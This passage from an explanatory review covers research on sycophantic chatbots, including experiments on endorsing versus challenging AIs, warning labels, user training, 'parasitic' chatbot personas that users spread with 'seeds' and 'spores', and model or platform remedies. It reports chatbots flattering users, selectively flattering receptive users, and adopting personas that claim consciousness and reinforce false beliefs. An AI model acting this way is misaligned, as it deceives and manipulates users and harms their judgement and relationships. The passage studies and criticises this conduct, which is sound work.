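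The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict like those on the forum and read a single reply. In the third, 800 people had an eight-turn conversation with an AI about a conflict from their own lives. The AI either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. The table shows the results of these conversations, on seven-point scales.

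| Participants' answers after the conversation | Difference when the AI endorsed their actions |
|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise, make amends or change | −0.49 |
| Quality of the AI's replies | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the AI again for similar questions | +0.61 |

The third row shows that ratings create an incentive to endorse. A disapproving reply would have to be about half a point better in other ways to get the same rating as an endorsing one.

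Participants often described the endorsing AI as objective, fair or honest. In one of the experiments with imagined conflicts, Cheng and colleagues told some people that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. People rated the reply lower when they thought it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much.

These experiments compared an approving AI with a disapproving one, with no neutral AI, partly because people often read neutral replies as approval. They can't show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. The disapproving AI also heard only one side of the real conflicts, so it wasn't necessarily right about them.

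Lujain Ibrahim and several of the same researchers addressed the first problem in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, posted in May 2026). They compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one and a challenging one. Because language models tend to express approval, the researchers had a second model remove affirming language from the neutral AI's replies.

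In the longest of their experiments, 1,364 US adults were assigned to one of the three AIs or to a group without AI. Those with an AI discussed personal problems with it in 12 sessions over three weeks. Compared with the neutral group, users of the sycophantic AI became less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7), though they spent as much time with others. They were also nearly as inclined to seek advice from the AI as from friends and family. They did not become less intellectually humble or feel significantly more certain of their views than the neutral group.

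In a further experiment with 1,099 people, those who had one sycophantic conversation about a conflict did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who had a neutral one. Some of the large difference that Cheng and colleagues found may therefore have come from the disapproving AI making people reconsider. But both results could be true, because people can feel more in the right without blaming the other person more.

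The researchers also let 500 people try all three AIs without labels and choose one to continue with. 54.6% chose the sycophantic AI, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. Those who chose it were more likely to say that the AI understood them best, while those who chose the challenging AI more often said that it gave the most objective advice.

### Warnings and lessons about flattery

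Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues then tested whether a warning would help (*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, 2026). They had 2,610 people talk to a sycophantic AI about a real conflict. One group saw no label, and a second saw a banner saying that the chatbot was an AI. A third group's banner added that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and a fourth group's also said that this could harm their relationships and well-being.

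The plain AI label had no detectable effect. The two explicit warnings reduced people's trust in the AI by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations and made it seem slightly less objective. But people felt just as understood, and none of the labels significantly changed how right they thought they were or how willing they were to repair the conflict.

This null result is stronger for willingness to repair the conflict than for feeling in the right. The researchers had decided in advance that an effect below 0.15 standard deviations would be too small to matter. For willingness to repair, the confidence interval for the strongest warning excludes a benefit of that size. For feeling in the right, the estimated benefit was 0.09 and the interval reaches 0.20, so a small benefit remains possible. Even a benefit of 0.20 would remove only about a third of the difference between the endorsing and disapproving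 AIs, which the published figures from Cheng and colleagues' live conversations imply was about 0.6 standard deviations.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a warning changes what people think of the AI, while flattery may work by making them feel understood. People may also accept that others fall for flattery but doubt that they do themselves. The researchers cite older work in which flattery still influenced people who knew it was insincere, and a study by Marvel and Ju in which labels did not stop sycophantic AI from making people overconfident in political discussions.

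A lesson can involve more effort from people than a banner does. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) trained people to ask questions in a way that gives the AI less to agree with. Their 60 participants, who had little experience with chatbots, ranked items by usefulness in imaginary survival situations. They then discussed each ranking with GPT-4o and submitted a final version, which the researchers compared with an expert ranking.

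All 60 participants did two tasks, watched a video that mentioned sycophancy, had further training and then did two more tasks. In the further training, 28 learned to write clear prompts, and the other 32 learned to leave out their own assumptions, ask for criticism and request evidence.

The training about sycophancy did not make final rankings more accurate. The AI also repeated participants' wrong choices as often as before, although it became less likely to rank them in the same positions. The training may not have caused that change, because the AI had followed the trained group's ordering of wrong items more closely than the control group's to begin with, and unusually high figures tend to fall when measured again. The experiment had only 60 participants, and the control group had also heard about sycophancy, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

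The approach still makes sense, because a user who asks "What are the arguments for and against?" gives the AI no opinion to agree with. *Ask don't tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) also proposes reducing sycophancy by changing how the user's input is framed. This lesson doesn't require people to resist praise they have already read, but it works only if they remember it when they are upset and want someone to take their side.

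People could also learn that a sycophantic AI's agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Suppose an AI approves of 90% of users who were in the right and 51% of those who were in the wrong, the latter being the rate for the models on the Reddit posts. If a user initially thinks there is a 50% chance she was in the right, the AI's approval should raise her estimate only to 64%. Its disapproval should lower her estimate to 17%, because this AI rarely criticises people who were in the right. She should therefore take its criticism much more seriously than its praise. People in the University of Michigan study described earlier did roughly the opposite, since only agreement significantly changed their confidence.

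### Ideas that spread because people repeat them

Flattery affects one user at a time, but some of what chatbots write spreads from person to person. An idea's memetic fitness is its tendency to be repeated, whether or not it is true. Suppose a chatbot writes two messages about itself, one explaining that language models can write convincingly about having feelings, and the other claiming that the AI has woken up and chosen this particular reader. If every 100 people who share the first message lead 90 others to share it, and every 100 who share the second lead 110 others to share it, then after 20 rounds the second will have about 55 times as many new sharers as the first. This can happen even if the second message wasn't written to persuade anyone and most people who see it ignore it.

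Selection of this kind can happen in at least three ways:

- **Sharing.** People repost the outputs they find moving or exciting, and others use them as prompts to get similar outputs.
- **Choice of model.** Users return to systems whose answers they enjoy, which gives companies a reason to keep those systems and build more like them.
- **Training data.** Text that people post online can become training data for later models, which may then produce more of it.

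The earlier argument about optimisers concerned a search for outputs that one evaluator would wrongly approve. Here the search runs across a whole population, and an idea can succeed if it reaches the few people most eager to spread it. A course that makes the average person more careful may not reach those people, or they may not want it.

### Chatbot personas and their users

*The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Adele Lopez, 2025) gives the most detailed description of such a process. Lopez looked through hundreds of accounts, mostly on Reddit, whose owners posted on behalf of a persona that a chatbot had adopted. The personas typically claimed to be conscious and wrote about spirals, recursion and awakening. Lopez found almost no cases before January 2025 and a sharp rise at the start of April, so the update that OpenAI withdrew later that month can't have started the rise. Most cases seemed to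 begin with GPT-4o.

Some users spread the personas by posting "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. Lopez tried a few of these on a later version of ChatGPT, and about half worked. Others saved "spores", files that describe a particular persona so that a user can recreate it later or in another company's model. Many also published long manifestos, often saying they wanted to get the ideas into the training data of future models.

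Lopez calls the relationship parasitic when it harms the user, mainly because most of the personas reinforced false beliefs. She adds that a parasite doesn't have to intend harm, and that some cases seemed harmless or even helpful.

Her evidence shows that this behaviour exists, but not how common it is. She searched for such accounts and could see only people who posted publicly. She had few full transcripts, so she often couldn't tell whether the user or the chatbot had first suggested spreading the persona. She thinks that drug use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism make people more susceptible, but she had no comparison group. A commenter on *The Rise of Parasitic AI* offered another explanation, that users may be acting from misguided altruism because they believe they are helping conscious beings in trouble. If so, a lesson on manipulation would not address the belief that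 motivates them.

Later writing has developed the theory more than the evidence. *Persona Parasitology*, for example, derives predictions about personas from the biology of parasites. A systematic study could sample conversations at random instead of starting from known cases, and record who first proposed sharing the persona. It could also test whether seeds spread further than other unusual prompts.

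### Whether protecting individuals is enough

Some supporters of inoculation hope that it can protect a population in the way that vaccination does. If enough people are immune, a disease can't find new hosts fast enough and dies out, which also protects those who aren't immune. Applied to ideas, the model begins with R₀, the average number of people to whom each sharer passes an idea when nobody has had a lesson. If a lesson reaches a share c of the population and prevents a share s of the sharing among those it reaches, the new number is

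R = R₀ × (1 − c × s)

The idea dies out when R is below 1, which happens when c is greater than (1 − 1/R₀) / s. The table shows the share of people a lesson must reach to bring R down to 1.

| R₀ | Lesson prevents 20% of sharing | Lesson prevents 50% | Lesson prevents 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 83% | 33% | 21% |
| 1.5 | impossible | 67% | 42% |
| 2 | impossible | 100% | 63% |
| 3 | impossible | impossible | 83% |

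A weak lesson can therefore stop an idea that was barely spreading but not one that spreads easily, though it may slow that idea considerably. If R₀ is 1.5 and a lesson that prevents 20% of sharing reaches everyone, R falls to 1.2. In the tenth round of sharing, there are then about six new sharers for each original one, instead of 58.

The model assumes that people mix at random, that the lesson works equally well for everyone and that its effect lasts. But the gains from inoculation fade, and the people Lopez describes gather in their own online communities, where almost everyone they meet is sympathetic. An idea can keep spreading in such a group even if most of the wider population would reject it. It can also change as people repeat it, until the lesson no longer applies to it.

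The simple model leaves out the fact that chatbots can produce the same idea again for someone who has never met another sharer. If R is 0.8, each case that begins with a chatbot leads to five cases in total, including the first (1 / (1 − 0.8)). A lesson that reduces R to 0.64 lowers that total by 44%, to 2.8. A change to the chatbot that prevents 90% of the cases that begin with it would prevent 90% of the total. But if R is above 1, reducing the number of cases that begin with a chatbot would only delay the spread, so people's willingness to share would still matter.

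Flattery doesn't spread from user to user, so herd immunity doesn't apply in the same way, but users do affect each other through their ratings. Suppose flattery raises every user's rating by half a point, and a course teaches a fifth of users to stop rewarding it. The average gain falls to 0.4 points, so training still favours flattery. If those users instead took half a point off for flattery, the average gain would fall to 0.3. It would reach zero only when half of all users did this. A model that could recognise the users who took the course might flatter everyone else, as the chatbot in Williams and colleagues' simulations did with its most receptive users.

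### Changing the model or the platform

According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users when the company withdrew the flattering update, and fully restoring the earlier version took about 24 hours. The withdrawal didn't require those users to recognise the flattery or want it to stop.

Developers can also change how a model gives advice. Ibrahim and colleagues, who tested the warning labels, suggest that models could present several perspectives or ask questions that help users think a problem through. Cheng and colleagues want regulators to consider requiring tests for sycophancy before a model is released. These tests need to include both users who are right and users who are wrong, just as tests of evaluators need both good and bad answers.

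Removing the flattery doesn't guarantee good advice. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* examines a method for training models that has only its name in common with inoculation lessons for people. Developers train a model on prompts that explicitly ask for an unwanted behaviour, hoping that it won't behave that way when nobody asks. In a test with false arithmetic claims about greatest common divisors, the method rarely taught the model to correct the user and give the right answer.

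Companies also have a commercial reason not to make their models less flattering, since users who miss the flattery can switch to a competitor. Letting users choose a style wouldn't solve this, because many people in the May 2026 study chose the sycophantic AI. A standard for all companies would make it harder to gain users through flattery, though people could still ask a model to take their side.

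Platforms can slow the spread of personas by removing seeds or limiting how widely they circulate. Lopez reports that moderators of ordinary Reddit forums quickly shut down the persona posts, but that users often responded by creating their own forums. The moderation probably protected people who would have come across the posts by chance, while leaving the most committed users in groups where nobody disagreed with them. Developers face a similar problem, because a user whose chatbot no longer produces a persona can use spores to try to recreate it in another company's model.
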